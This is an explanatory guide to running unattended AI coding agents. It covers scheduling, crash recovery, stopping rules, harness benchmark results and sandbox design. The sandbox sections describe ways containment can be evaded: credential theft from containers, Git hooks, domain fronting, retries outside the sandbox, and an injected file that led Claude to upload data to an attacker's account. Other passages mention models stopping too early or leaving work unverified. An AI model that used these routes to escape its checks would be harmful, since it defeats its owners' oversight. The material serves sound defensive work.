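When a computer wakes, the desktop app checks the past seven days for missed runs and starts only the most recent one. A task scheduled for nine in the morning may therefore run at eleven at night. A late run is fine for a bug fix but not for a summary of the day's meetings, so Anthropic suggests writing a cut-off time into the prompt. OpenClaw also catches up by default, but according to its *Manage automations*, the owner can have it skip recurring runs it missed while offline. This avoids stale reminders but loses the work those runs would have done.

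A cloud task can run without a laptop, but it still depends on the owner's accounts. If its GitHub connection expires, the task skips its runs until the owner reconnects. It resumes automatically if the owner does so within 72 hours. Otherwise, it turns off until the owner turns it back on.

The cloud service also treats the saved prompt as the session's assignment but not as approval for actions during the run, because the prompt only proves that someone with access to the account stored it earlier. The four roles in Codex's prompts don't make this distinction.

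### Continuing a conversation or starting afresh

A scheduled run can continue an existing conversation or begin with an empty one. OpenClaw's *heartbeat* originally ran the agent in the user's main conversation, by default every 30 minutes, or every hour with some kinds of Anthropic login. According to OpenClaw's earlier documentation, the harness sent a fixed prompt telling the model to read a checklist called `HEARTBEAT.md` and to reply `HEARTBEAT_OK` if nothing needed attention. The harness dropped that reply, so the user saw a message only when there was something to report. If the checklist existed but was empty, the harness did not call the model for that run.

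An agent that runs in the main conversation has the user's earlier messages as context, which helps it notice, for example, that a promised email never arrived. It can also resume old tasks that nobody wants done, and the default prompt told it not to "infer or repeat old tasks from prior chats".

The shared conversation also costs more. A run every 30 minutes makes 48 runs a day. If each makes one model call and reads 20,000 tokens in a fresh session, the agent reads 960,000 tokens a day. If the runs share a session and each leaves 500 tokens behind, the second run reads 20,500, the third 21,000 and the last 43,500. The day's total is

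48 × 20,000 + 500 × (48 × 47) / 2 = 1,524,000 tokens.

The next day starts at 44,000 tokens a run. After a week without compaction, the model has read about 34.9 million tokens in the shared session, compared with 6.7 million in fresh sessions. A five-minute prompt cache wouldn't help much, because it expires long before the next heartbeat. OpenClaw estimates that a fresh session cuts each run from about 100,000 tokens to between 2,000 and 5,000. That difference is larger because a real main conversation already has a long history.

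If the heartbeat used a cheaper model, the main conversation could stay on that model after the heartbeat finished. The user's next message might then fail because the history no longer fitted in the model's smaller context window.

OpenClaw has since stopped using a separate heartbeat mechanism. Its *Heartbeat migration* describes how an upgrade turns each existing heartbeat into an ordinary automation job, with its own schedule, prompt, model and notes, which the owner can edit or delete. New installations get a job called "Proactive check", which still runs in the main conversation, normally every 30 minutes. The change removed some of the heartbeat's special handling, including the suppression of duplicate messages, so a user may receive the same news twice.

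Owners can now choose the session for each job. OpenClaw's *Automation payloads* lists the main session, a fresh session, a named session that keeps its history between runs, and a compromise called "current", in which the job runs separately, reads only the last part of the conversation where the user created it, and posts its answer there. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* recommends that users of its Hermes agent choose the shared conversation if the prompt depends on it and a fresh session if the job is self-contained. For independent runs, OpenAI's *Automations* likewise recommends the Codex app's standalone automations, which start afresh each time.

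The nightly job is self-contained, so a fresh session suits it, but its one-sentence prompt can lead to duplicate work. Monday's run fixes the spreadsheet bug and opens a draft pull request. Nobody reviews the draft on Tuesday, so the bug stays open at the top of the list. Tuesday night's session has no record of Monday's work, so it picks the same bug and opens a second draft. The owner can prevent this by also telling the agent in the prompt to skip any bug that already has a pull request.

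### After a crash

Software failures can cause the same duplication within a single night. If the server running the job fails at 2:40, anything the harness hasn't saved elsewhere is lost. *Long-Running AI Agent Runtime in 2026*, an engineer's guide to running such jobs, recommends keeping two kinds of record outside the process that runs the loop. The harness adds every model call, tool call, result and error to the *event log* as it happens. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the job's state, including its changes to files, which lets a new process continue without replaying the whole log. The new process loads the latest checkpoint, reads the events after it and starts the next step. The only uncertainty is whether the step under way when the server failed had finished.

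Tonight that step was opening the pull request. The harness logged the model's request and sent it to GitHub, which created the pull request. The server died before GitHub's confirmation arrived, so the log contains a request without a result. The log would look the same if the server had died before sending the request. If the new process repeats the request, the team may find two drafts in the morning, and if it doesn't, the team may find none.

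Job queues and workflow engines usually repeat the step, a policy called *at-least-once* execution. Repeating a file search does no harm and a duplicate draft is easy to close, but repeating a payment charges the customer twice. To prevent this, the harness can give each such action an *idempotency key*, a label that it stores before acting and sends with every attempt. (An action is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once.) The service recognises a repeated key and returns the earlier result instead of acting again. If a service doesn't support keys, the harness can at least check for an existing pull request from the same branch before it opens another.

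The guide builds the key from the session's ID, the tool call's ID and a detail such as the branch name or invoice number. This works if the new process repeats the logged tool call. If the job restarts from the beginning, it has a new session ID, a new tool call ID and probably a new branch name, so the second request looks unrelated to the first. For the nightly job, a safer key would combine the scheduled date and the bug's number in Linear, which stay the same after a complete restart.

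OpenClaw handles the uncertainty differently for conversations and scheduled jobs. After a crash, it resumes an interrupted conversation by sending the model a generated message, telling it that a restart cut off the last turn and to continue from the record. OpenClaw's *Restart recovery* limits this to three retries and, for sub-agents, abandons work that stopped more than two hours ago, so that a machine that was off overnight doesn't revive it. The scheduler runs scheduled jobs again later rather than resuming them this way, so a nightly job could open a second pull request unless its prompt or tools guarded against it.

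OpenClaw has stronger protection against duplicate messages. Before a one-time job sends its result, the harness records that it is about to send it. If the harness crashes after that point, it leaves the job disabled and marks the delivery "Unknown", and a person has to ask the recipient whether the message arrived before trying again. OpenClaw's *How automations work* warns that this protection doesn't cover the side effects of commands, scripts and other tools. For jobs that start from a stream of events, OpenClaw never retries a failed run, because the action might not be safe to repeat. This avoids duplicates, but some work is lost.

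### Rules that end the work

A person watching can interrupt a run that is making no progress, but an unattended overnight run needs automatic rules for stopping. The simplest is a *step limit*, a maximum number of passes through the loop. It can end the run at a bad moment, for example after the nightly job has pushed its branch but before it has opened the pull request. It also controls cost poorly, because later calls have longer prompts, so doubling the limit can nearly quadruple the tokens the model reads. A `/goal` condition can include "or stop after 20 turns", but the evaluator judges that clause by reading the conversation, and no code enforces it. One turn can also contain any number of steps.

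A *time limit* has to suit the job. OpenClaw limits a scheduled run in a fresh session to 60 minutes unless the owner sets a different time. That is plenty for summarizing an inbox, but a slow test suite could take longer even when nothing is wrong. Stopping the run also can't withdraw a request the agent has already sent.

The runtime guide recommends a *budget* of tokens for each run and repeats Osmani's warning that a badly budgeted day-long session can spend a week's money in an afternoon. A budget for each run doesn't limit the number of runs, so a heartbeat that runs 48 times a day could stay within budget each time and still be expensive. A limit on the whole account can prevent this, but it also stops jobs that were working properly, and it may not stop the spending. When a cloud task reaches its owner's subscription limit, Anthropic rejects further runs until the limit resets. If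 the organisation has turned on usage credits, the runs continue at metered prices instead.

Expiry removes jobs that owners still want as well as ones they have forgotten. If an owner set up the nightly job as a session task and forgot the seven-day rule, they might not notice for some time that the drafts had stopped.

Limits on *repeated failure* depend on what the harness counts as a failure. OpenClaw waits longer after each failed run of a recurring job, from 30 seconds up to an hour, and disables a timed job after ten failures in a row. OpenClaw's *Automation delivery* explains that only execution errors count, such as an unreachable model provider or a run that exceeds its time limit. If the model replies that it couldn't do the task, the run counts as a success, because the scheduler does not interpret the reply. A nightly job that had lost access to the bug list could report the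 problem every night for a year without reaching the limit. Anthropic's cloud service has the same weakness, because it lists a run as "Succeeded" if the session ended without an error, even if a blocked network request kept the agent from doing any work.

The harness can also let the model decide that it has finished. In a loop where the model sets the pace, it can cancel its own next wake-up. Models often stop too early, and the runtime guide lists this among the failures that harnesses still have to guard against. The guide recommends treating every requirement as unmet until a separate evaluator, which can read the files but not change them, confirms it. OpenClaw catches one simple case by prompting once more for the actual result if a scheduled run's first reply is only something like "on it" and no sub-agent is still working on the answer.

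A model can also fail to stop. Claude Code interrupts a goal if the model keeps answering the evaluator for several turns without using a tool. This would not catch a model that ran the same failing test every turn, because running a test counts as using a tool. A model could also wait indefinitely for background work. If a command is still running after 30 minutes, Claude Code starts a turn to check on it. Recent versions start at most three such turns in an idle session before waiting for the user.

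Even a separate evaluator can end a goal too soon if it sees only the conversation. Suppose the condition for the nightly job is that the last-row test passes. The model runs the test, which passes, then breaks the code again while tidying it and doesn't rerun the test. The latest result in the conversation is still a pass, so the evaluator would probably accept it. Claude Code also supports a *Stop hook*, which runs the owner's script or prompt at the end of every turn. A script could rerun the test before letting the agent finish.

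## How much do the loop and its prompts improve the results?

Any of the dozens of steps in the nightly job can go wrong. Suppose each step succeeds 99% of the time, errors are independent, and a single error ruins the run. A run of n steps then succeeds with probability 0.99ⁿ, which is 90% for ten steps, 37% for a hundred and less than 1% for five hundred.

Now suppose the harness checks every step, the check catches 90% of errors, and the harness repeats a step until it passes. If p is the chance that an attempt is right and c is the share of errors the check catches, the chance that an accepted step is right is

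q = p / (p + (1 − p)(1 − c)) = 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.01 × 0.1) ≈ 0.999.

A hundred steps then all succeed with probability q¹⁰⁰, or about 90%. Without the check, the model would have to make about a tenth as many errors to do as well.

This result depends on independent errors, a reliable check and steps that the harness can undo, but errors in real runs often share a cause. If half of all bugs are easy and produce no errors, and the other half produce errors in 2% of steps, the average error rate is still 1%, but 57% of hundred-step runs succeed without any check. Shared causes also make retries less useful. A model that misreads the customer's complaint may misread it the same way each time, and a check that misses one error in ten is more likely than not to let that mistake through within seven attempts.

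The check may also catch far fewer than 90% of errors. If it catches half, the hundred-step run succeeds 60% of the time. Anthropic's evaluator for application building tested superficially at first, and even after several rounds of tuning it missed bugs in deeply nested features. Finally, the harness can redo a file edit, but it can't take back an email, so the check has to come before steps that can't be undone.

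The arithmetic is too pessimistic in one respect, because many errors aren't fatal. When Pan and colleagues ran one of their harnesses on SWE-bench Verified, the agent made about 63 tool calls per task, and roughly 7% of them failed. If every failed call had ruined the run, the agent would have solved about 1% of tasks, but it solved 73%. The loop puts the error message into the next prompt, so the model can try something else. Failed tool calls are the easiest errors to recover from, though, because the model gets an error message, which it doesn't get when it misreads a complaint.

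In February 2026 OpenAI reported that some of SWE-bench Verified's tests reject correct fixes and that models had seen some of its problems in training. These flaws hardly matter when one score is 1% and the other is 73%, but they do when two harnesses differ by a few points.

### Adding one part at a time

Researchers measure what a harness contributes by keeping the model the same and changing the software around it. Pan and colleagues tested gpt-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, by adding one module at a time to a basic harness that solved 73.0% of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. Saving working state to files raised the score to 75.6%. A module they call "self-evolution", which seems to help by improving the decision to retry, raised it to 78.8%. Adding a separate verifier doubled the number of agent calls and solved only one more task than the basic harness. Generating several candidate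 fixes used five times as many agent calls and lowered the score to 71.4%. Given the benchmark's flaws, only the largest of these differences means much.

The same modules had different effects on OSWorld, a set of tasks on a desktop computer. Saving state to files raised the score from 44.4% to 58.3%, the verifier raised it to 52.8%, and compressing the context lowered it to 36.1%. These percentages are consistent with a set of 36 tasks, which would make the verifier's gain three tasks. Pan and colleagues conclude that a module helps when it brings the work closer to what the benchmark accepts. A verifier whose criteria differ from the benchmark's can approve work that the benchmark rejects, which makes it the unreliable check in the arithmetic above.

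A harness that suits one model can also hold another back, so its published score may not carry over to a different model. Researchers at Stanford automatically built a harness for Terminal-Bench 2, a set of command-line tasks, and reported a score of 76.4% with Claude Opus 4.6. With gpt-5.4-mini, the same harness scored 36.0% and read 10.4 million tokens per task. When Pan and colleagues instead gave Codex the harness's policy as plain instructions, gpt-5.4-mini scored 57.3% and read 3.1 million tokens per task. That setup also used Codex's own machinery, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the harness's code.

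### Harnesses that a model rewrites

Tuning a harness by hand for every new model is slow, so several groups have automated it. *Agentic Harness Engineering* (Lin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) started with a harness whose only tool was a command shell. In each round, GPT-5.4 attempted the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2 at least twice. A second agent condensed the records into reports on why attempts had failed, and a third edited the harness's files. The third agent had to predict which tasks each edit would fix and which it might break. After the next round, the system compared these predictions with the results and reversed edits that had not worked. The third agent could not change the model's settings or the grading program to raise the score.

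Ten rounds took about 32 hours and raised the score from 69.7% to 77.0%, compared with 71.9% for Codex. To find the source of the gain, Lin and colleagues put each new part into the original harness by itself:

- *Long-term memory* scored 75.3%. It held twelve lessons from earlier failures, such as leaving a margin when a task has a performance target.
- *Tools* scored 73.0%. The shell had grown to 1,364 lines and now showed hints from nearby files with each command.
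- *Middleware*, code that intervenes between steps, scored 71.9%. It mainly forced a final check before the agent could finish.
- *The system prompt* scored 67.4%, below the original harness. It had gained 79 lines of general working rules.

The new prompt alone lost about two tasks, too few to show that its rules did harm, but the rules clearly brought no gain by themselves. Lin and colleagues think the rules depended on the other parts. The result doesn't mean that wording is unimportant, because lessons in memory also reach the model as text, and specific lessons helped even though general advice did not.

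The parts also interfered with each other. On the 30 hardest tasks, memory alone scored 63.3% and the full harness 53.3%, because several parts each required more verification, which used up the available steps. The editing agent predicted about half of the tasks its edits would fix, but only 11% of those they would break.

The 7.3-point gain probably overestimates what the harness would add elsewhere, because Lin and colleagues tuned and scored it on the same 89 tasks and reported the best version. On SWE-bench Verified, the tuned harness solved 75.6% of tasks, compared with 75.2% for the original harness. That difference is two tasks out of 500, which is far too small to be meaningful on a flawed benchmark, though the tuned harness also used 12% fewer tokens. It raised the scores of three models from other companies by 5.1 to 10.1 points, but again on the original 89 tasks.

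In *Grow the Harness, Not the Context*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) began with a program that could call a model and tools but had no loop or strategy. When it failed on some of 200 training tasks, an optimiser model rewrote the functions involved, turning recurring decisions such as when to retry or stop into ordinary code. Each series of changes stayed in the program only if success on 50 other tasks did not fall. They then compared the resulting program, the grown harness, with a plain tool-calling loop on a final 50 tasks that had not been used for tuning. BrowseComp-Plus tests research in a fixed collection of documents, and WebArena-Verified tests work on websites. Each pair of figures below gives the plain loop first and the grown harness second.

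| Task set | Model | Success | Model calls per task | Cost of 50 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-120b | 40.0% → 49.3% | 32.7 → 6.0 | $6.70 → $0.87 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | gpt-oss-20b | 40.0% → 39.3% | 24.8 → 6.0 | $2.03 → $0.52 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Qwen3.5-4B | 12.0% → 29.3% | 29.6 → 5.5 | $8.33 → $0.81 |
| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-120b | 30.0% → 45.3% | 26.3 → 3.8 | $2.72 → $0.10 |
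| WebArena-Verified | gpt-oss-20b | 12.7% → 44.7% | 22.3 → 1.8 | $0.39 → $0.03 |
| WebArena-Verified | Qwen3.5-4B | 6.7% → 45.3% | 37.8 → 5.4 | $7.26 → $0.10 |

With only 50 tasks, most of the success rates for the grown harness are uncertain by 12 or 13 points either way. The gain in the first row could be due to chance, but the gains for the two smaller models on WebArena-Verified are too large to be. The cost also clearly falls, although the figures exclude the cost of the optimiser. In the fourth row, the grown harness saves about five cents per task. If growing it had cost $500, for example, it would have to run almost 10,000 tasks to pay for itself.

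All three models scored about 45% on WebArena-Verified, although the largest has thirty times as many parameters as the smallest. Code evidently handled most of the steps that a strong model would have done better than a weak one. It included routines for shopping, Reddit and map tasks, which would be useless elsewhere. The routine steps of the nightly job could also become code, but the model would still be needed to find the fault, because that work differs from bug to bug.

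Sometimes the new code replaces the model's part in the task. *SIA* (Hebbar, Manawat and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the company Hexo Labs, describes an agent that improved a harness for LawBench, where the task is to match a Chinese criminal case to one of 191 charges. Changes to the harness alone raised the score from 13.5% to 50.0%. The agent had rebuilt the harness around a conventional text classifier, a type of statistical program that predates language models. The gain is useful to anyone who needs cases classified, but it isn't evidence that the loop made the language model better at law.

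### The case for little machinery

The harness that Lin and colleagues started from is also some of the best evidence that simple harnesses can perform well. With one tool and no memory or sub-agents, it scored 69.7% on Terminal-Bench 2, about two points behind Codex and well ahead of OpenCode, which scored 47.2%. Mini-SWE-Agent, which has a 100-line core, also supports simple harnesses, but the evidence is weaker because Barbaste and colleagues compared scores that developers reported for their own agents on SWE-bench Verified, a flawed benchmark.

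In 2024, Agentless, which runs a fixed chain of steps, was competitive with looping agents on SWE-bench Lite, a smaller set of bug reports. Models at the time were much less able to choose their own steps over a long run, so the result is weak evidence about which design is better now.

Improvements in models have since made other parts unnecessary. The engineer behind Anthropic's application-building harness dropped its sprints after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, and argues that each part of a harness is based on an assumption about what the model can't do alone. These assumptions may be wrong, and they can go out of date with the next model.

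The same engineer's web design experiment suggests that people can credit the loop with improvements that came from the prompt. Each run went through 5 to 15 rounds of criticism and revision. Even before any criticism, the first drafts were noticeably better than designs made without the grading criteria in the prompt. Later versions tended to be better still, but the engineer regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the final one. These comparisons rest on one person's judgement, without scores.

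The evidence is mixed on whether better models need less help from a harness. Li and colleagues' smallest model gained the most, which fits that idea. Lin and colleagues offer a similar explanation for their results with other companies' models, but the weakest of their three models gained the least. The result for GPT-6 Astra, a very strong model that OpenAI released in September 2026, is harder to explain this way, because changing the harness raised its score by more than a third of the scale.

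### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how many actions it takes compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports headline results on non-public tasks of 62.7% with the *Standard harness* and 99.9% with the *Provider Adapter harness*. These results come from different settings for how much the model reasons, so the fairest comparison is along a row of this table.

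| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard | Cost, Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The harnesses differ in what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, the model receives all the information it needs to solve a game, but it has to write anything it will need later in visible notes. The Provider Adapter preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts the conversation when it gets long.

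OpenAI had already studied this difference with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again from its past moves and brief notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as many tokens. OpenAI was testing its own model and recommending its own service, but ARC Prize's results with Astra are consistent with its findings.

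ARC Prize uses the Standard score to compare models because every company's model gets the same minimal interface, so a difference in score can't come from one company having written better software for managing context. ARC Prize also believes that a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions. The Provider Adapter score measures how well a model performs with the features its maker designed for it.

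OpenAI prefers the second kind of test, even for comparing models, because it trains its models with retained reasoning and customers use them that way. This objection has some merit, because a common interface is not equally hard for every model, and one trained to rely on its earlier reasoning may lose more when the harness discards it. But if each company supplied its own interface, nobody could tell how much of a lead came from the model. ARC Prize now publishes both scores, which is better than choosing one.

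Small differences in the table mean little, because ARC Prize bases each score on a single run. For example, Astra did better with no reasoning than with low effort on the Standard harness, which may be chance. But the gap between the harnesses is at least 35 points at every effort level.

Neither harness contains a strategy for the games. The Decoder describes a test with Duke University in which Claude Opus 4.6, using a hand-made harness, scored 97.1% on a game the harness was built for and 0% on an unfamiliar one. The official leaderboard excludes such harnesses because the scores would measure the ingenuity of the people who wrote them.

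### What a score measures

With the Standard harness, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% and Astra later scored 62.7%, a very large rise. Many people instead compared Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, which came from a different harness. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out this mismatch and admits that the site's own launch coverage made the same comparison.

A model and a harness can each make the other more useful, so their contributions don't simply add up. Dividing the whole rise into 55 points for the better model and 37 for the better harness depends on counting the model change first. If Sol had scored 40% on the same tasks with the Provider Adapter, one could equally count the harness change first, and credit the harness with 32 points and the model with 60.

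A score therefore describes a model only in combination with a particular harness, set of tasks and budget. Testing several models in one harness shows which does best there, though the order might change in another. Testing one model in several harnesses shows what each harness adds for that model. When a company publishes a single score for its own model in its own product, a buyer can't tell how much of the result comes from the model and how much from the product.

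The owner of the nightly job could run a more useful test by collecting old bugs with known fixes and trying the job on them with and without a given component. Li and colleagues' results give an idea of how many bugs the test would need. With fifty, the owner could probably detect a component that doubled the success rate from 30% to 60%, but not one that added five percentage points.

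## What does a sandbox prevent, and what does it leave open?

In the nightly job, the sandbox confines the commands the model writes, while the model runs outside it on the provider's servers. The provider still receives any of the owner's code that the agent reads, because the harness sends those files to the model.

The operating system enforces these limits while a command is running, so they hold even if someone misjudged the command beforehand. Permission rules are weaker here because the harness applies them to the command's text before it starts. Suppose the owner has approved `npm test`, and the test script contains a line that sends the owner's passwords to a website. The approval lets the script run, but the sandbox can still block the connection because its limits also cover every program a command starts, as Anthropic's Claude Code documentation explains.

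Part of the agent may be outside the boundary, though. Claude Code's built-in sandbox covers only shell commands. The tools for reading files, editing them and fetching web pages follow permission rules instead, and connectors running on the user's machine have the user's full access. If the owner blocks a password file in the sandbox settings, a command can't read it but the agent's file-reading tool still can. Anthropic therefore doesn't consider the built-in sandbox enough by itself for fully unattended runs. The alternative is to run the whole Claude Code process inside a boundary.

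### Where the harness runs, and where the keys are

Moving the whole harness inside the sandbox closes those gaps, but usually puts its login credentials there too. A harness needs a login for its model provider and often has *tokens*, strings that work like passwords, for other services. The agent's commands can read any of these that are in the same container. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* warns that a malicious project can steal Codex's login this way when Codex runs with full access inside a development container.

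Managed Agents is Anthropic's service for running agents on its servers. Its first version, as described in Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, kept the loop, the session record and the agent's working files in one container. An attacker could obtain access tokens just by getting the model to read its own environment, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions.

Anthropic moved the harness out of the container. The harness now sends work in through one interface, `execute(name, input) → string`, which takes a tool's name and input and returns text. Access tokens for outside tools stay in a separate vault. When the model calls such a tool, a *proxy* (a program that relays requests) fetches the token and makes the call, so neither the container nor the harness holds the token.

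For Git, the service instead uses the repository's token to copy the code into the container, then builds the token into the copy's connection to the remote repository. The agent can then upload changes without handling the token. This protection depends on commands being unable to read the token from the connection's settings, and Anthropic doesn't explain what stops them from doing so.

The separation also made the service easier to repair and faster. If a container fails, the harness receives an ordinary tool error and can start another. Sessions no longer wait for a container they may not need, which cut the typical delay before the model's first output by about 60%.

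Keeping the harness outside the sandbox doesn't protect keys stored in readable files on the same computer. By default, commands in Claude Code's built-in sandbox can read almost the whole disk, including files that hold passwords, so the owner has to list each file to hide. Codex's cloud service makes configured secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies, then removes them before the agent starts.

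Sometimes one key has to stay inside the sandbox. In the setup that OpenAI's *Sandbox security* recommends for developers who build their own agents, the agent's code can read the key that connects its environment to OpenAI. That key can't authorise anything else, so a thief could do much less with it than with the developer's main key.

### Operating-system rules, containers and virtual machines

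The lightest form of isolation uses rules built into the operating system, which add very little delay. A program must go through the *kernel*, the core of the operating system, to open a file, start another program or use the network. Each such request is a *system call*. On Linux, Claude Code and Codex use bubblewrap to restrict which parts of the machine a command can reach, and a filter called seccomp can block particular system calls. On macOS, both products use Apple's Seatbelt framework. Under Claude Code's defaults, a sandboxed command can still read most of the disk and write to the project folder and a temporary folder.

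The command shares a kernel with everything else on the computer, so a fault in the kernel could expose the whole machine. Even without a fault, a command can get around the rules by writing a file that a program outside the sandbox runs later. For example, Git can run scripts called *hooks* whenever someone saves a change. If tonight's job could write a hook, the script would run with the owner's full access the next time the owner used Git. Both products therefore protect hooks against changes. Codex makes the entire `.git` folder read-only, so even an ordinary commit, which writes there, has to run outside the sandbox.

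A *container* gives a group of programs its own files, process list and network connections, but still uses the host's kernel. Commands inside it can reach only the host folders that the owner connects, so personal files are easy to leave out. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* gives a strict example with no network, no administrator rights, two gigabytes of memory and at most 100 processes. The memory and process limits stop a runaway test from freezing the machine. Anthropic rates a container's strength as dependent on its setup. If the owner connects the control channel for Docker, the common container software, a command inside the container effectively controls the host. A kernel fault could also expose the host and any other containers on it.

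A *user-space kernel* such as gVisor sits between the container and the real kernel, intercepting system calls and handling most of them itself. An attacker would first have to exploit a fault in gVisor and would then have only limited access to the real kernel. Claude.ai uses gVisor, as Willison notes in *How we contain Claude across products* (2026).

How much gVisor slows a program depends on what the program does. Pure computation runs at almost full speed, and simple system calls take about twice as long. Programs that constantly open and close files can run 10 to 200 times slower in the worst cases. Suppose the export tests take four minutes and spend one of them opening and closing files. The tests would take 13 minutes if those file operations ran 10 times slower, and almost three and a half hours if they ran 200 times slower.

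A *virtual machine* has its own kernel, and features of the processor separate it from the host. An attacker who exploits a fault in that kernel would need another fault to reach the host, either in the *hypervisor*, the software that runs virtual machines, or in the simulated devices it provides. Firecracker, which runs small virtual machines, leaves out most of those devices and can start a machine in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. Anthropic still rates the overhead of virtual machines as high in general, and it rates their strength the same as gVisor's, "excellent (with correct setup)".

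These layers protect what is outside them. A command run inside a virtual machine can still ruin a writable copy of the project stored there, or send the project elsewhere if the machine has a network connection. The layers can also fail in ways their designers didn't expect. Anthropic has put more engineering effort into containment than into supervising agents' actions, and says many of its most surprising security failures were in containment. Researchers have published flaws in agent sandboxes, and Forkast, a trade publication, considers the main target for attack to be the custom code that connects agents to their environments.

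### No network, a list of hosts, or open access

File limits and network limits depend on each other. If the network is open, a command can send out any file it can read. Blocking the network isn't enough if file access is unrestricted, because a command can then edit a settings file to allow network access on the next run.

By default, Codex runs local commands with no network access, the strictest network setting. This suits editing and testing, but commands can't download missing libraries. Text from the internet may still reach the model, because Codex's web search is a separate tool. By default, the search returns pages from an index that OpenAI maintains, which reduces exposure to planted instructions but doesn't eliminate it.

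On Linux, Claude Code runs each sandboxed command with no direct network connection, so the command's traffic has to go through a proxy outside the sandbox. If a command requests `registry.npmjs.org`, a source of JavaScript libraries, the proxy connects only if that name is on an allowlist of permitted hosts. The proxy normally blocks even an allowed name if it points to the owner's machine or to the special address from which cloud servers read their own settings, which can include credentials.

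By default, the proxy can read the name of the destination but not the encrypted contents, so it can't detect that a command is sending source code to an allowed host. A command may also be able to hide its real destination behind an allowed name, which is called *domain fronting*. An owner who needs more protection can use a proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but then every program in the sandbox has to trust that proxy's security certificate.

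In Codex, turning on network access for local commands removes all limits on destinations unless the owner also turns on a separate proxy feature. Someone who only wanted to download one library could easily give every later command access to the whole internet by accident.

Even a perfectly enforced allowlist controls only which services a command contacts directly. A command allowed to reach `github.com` to update the owner's repository could also upload the code to a stranger's repository there, because the host name is the same. According to wal.sh's *How We Contain Claude*, a malicious file once led Claude to upload files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the upload because Anthropic's own address was on the list. Anthropic responded with a proxy that also checks whose token the request carries.

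A service can also do things that the sandbox forbids. Many teams have their code host automatically test every new pull request on separate servers, which have their own network access and sometimes their own keys. When the nightly job opens its draft pull request, those servers run the agent's code outside the job's sandbox.

### Using a key without seeing it

The same kind of proxy can add credentials to requests. Claude Code can *mask* a key, so that commands get only a placeholder. When a command sends a request to a host the owner named for that key, the proxy replaces the placeholder with the real value. If the owner restricts a GitHub token to `api.github.com` and a command sends the placeholder to another site, that site receives only the placeholder.

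Masking has limits. The proxy has to decrypt traffic to make the replacement, which requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can't mask a file and blocks it instead, so tools that need the file stop working. On Linux, the owner can supply a pattern that picks out the secret part of a file, but if the pattern matches nothing, Claude Code leaves the real file readable by default.

A hidden key is hard to steal, but a command can still misuse it during the run. The proxy adds the key to the command's requests, so the command can do anything the key permits. The possible damage depends on the key's *scope*, meaning which repositories and actions it covers. A short lifetime limits the damage if the key leaks. A stolen one-hour token works for at most an hour, whereas a one-year token may work until somebody notices and cancels it.

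Anthropic's cloud sessions combine these measures. A proxy keeps the owner's GitHub token outside the virtual machine and issues credentials with a narrower scope for use inside. Anthropic's engineers don't want to rely on scope alone, because doing so assumes the model can't do much with limited access, which becomes a less safe assumption as models improve.

### Defaults and costs

| System | Isolation by default | Network for commands by default |
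|---|---|---|
| Claude Code on the user's machine | None until the user turns it on | Unrestricted by any sandbox; once the sandbox is on, no hosts until someone or something approves them |
| Codex on the user's machine | Operating-system rules | Off |
| Claude Code in the cloud | Virtual machine | Allowlist |
| Codex in the cloud | Container | On during setup, then off |

The Codex entries are based on its documentation in June 2026. Barbaste and colleagues cite Codex as their example of the fullest safety subsystem among the harnesses they studied, partly because it has a sandbox for each of the three main operating systems. Claude Code's sandbox doesn't work directly on Windows, so commands there run unconfined unless the user installs a Linux environment. Isolation was optional in OpenClaw in March 2026, so owners should check the setting before leaving a job unattended.

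Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance", because the user has to configure each new capability. Docker doesn't work inside Claude Code's sandbox, most database clients can't connect even to allowed hosts, and on macOS GitHub's command-line program may fail because it can't verify secure connections. The GitHub failure could stop the nightly job from opening its pull request.

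The owner can exclude a tool from the sandbox, but the tool then runs with the owner's full access, which may let the agent act outside the sandbox too. For example, `docker compose` follows instructions in a project file. If the owner excludes it, an agent that can edit that file can decide what runs outside the sandbox.

Commands can also run outside the sandbox when the owner hasn't excluded any. If a component the sandbox needs is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands without the sandbox. If a command fails inside the sandbox, the model may try to run it again outside. A person may have to approve that retry, but if an earlier rule allows the command, the retry is approved automatically. For an unattended job, the owner should set `failIfUnavailable` to true, which stops Claude Code from starting without its sandbox, and `allowUnsandboxedCommands` to false, which turns off the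 retry.

Codex has a similar pitfall. OpenAI's *Permissions* describes named profiles that combine file and network rules, which would suit a recurring job. But if an older sandbox setting remains in any active configuration file, Codex follows that setting instead of the profile.

People can also turn the protection off. In the Codex app, "Full access" is in the same menu as the default permissions, and OpenAI's *Sandbox* explains that it removes the file limits, the network limits and requests for approval. This option is tempting when a blocked host repeatedly causes a build to fail. OpenAI allows its own staff to use only the read-only mode and the mode that can write to the workspace, and its network policy requires approval for unfamiliar hosts.

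Isolation can also make an agent harder to monitor. Companies often install software that checks their computers for attacks, but it can't detect activity inside some sandboxes and virtual machines. Forkast reports that compliance teams have complained about this. A log of requests at the proxy would show some of what the agent did, but not what happened to the files inside.

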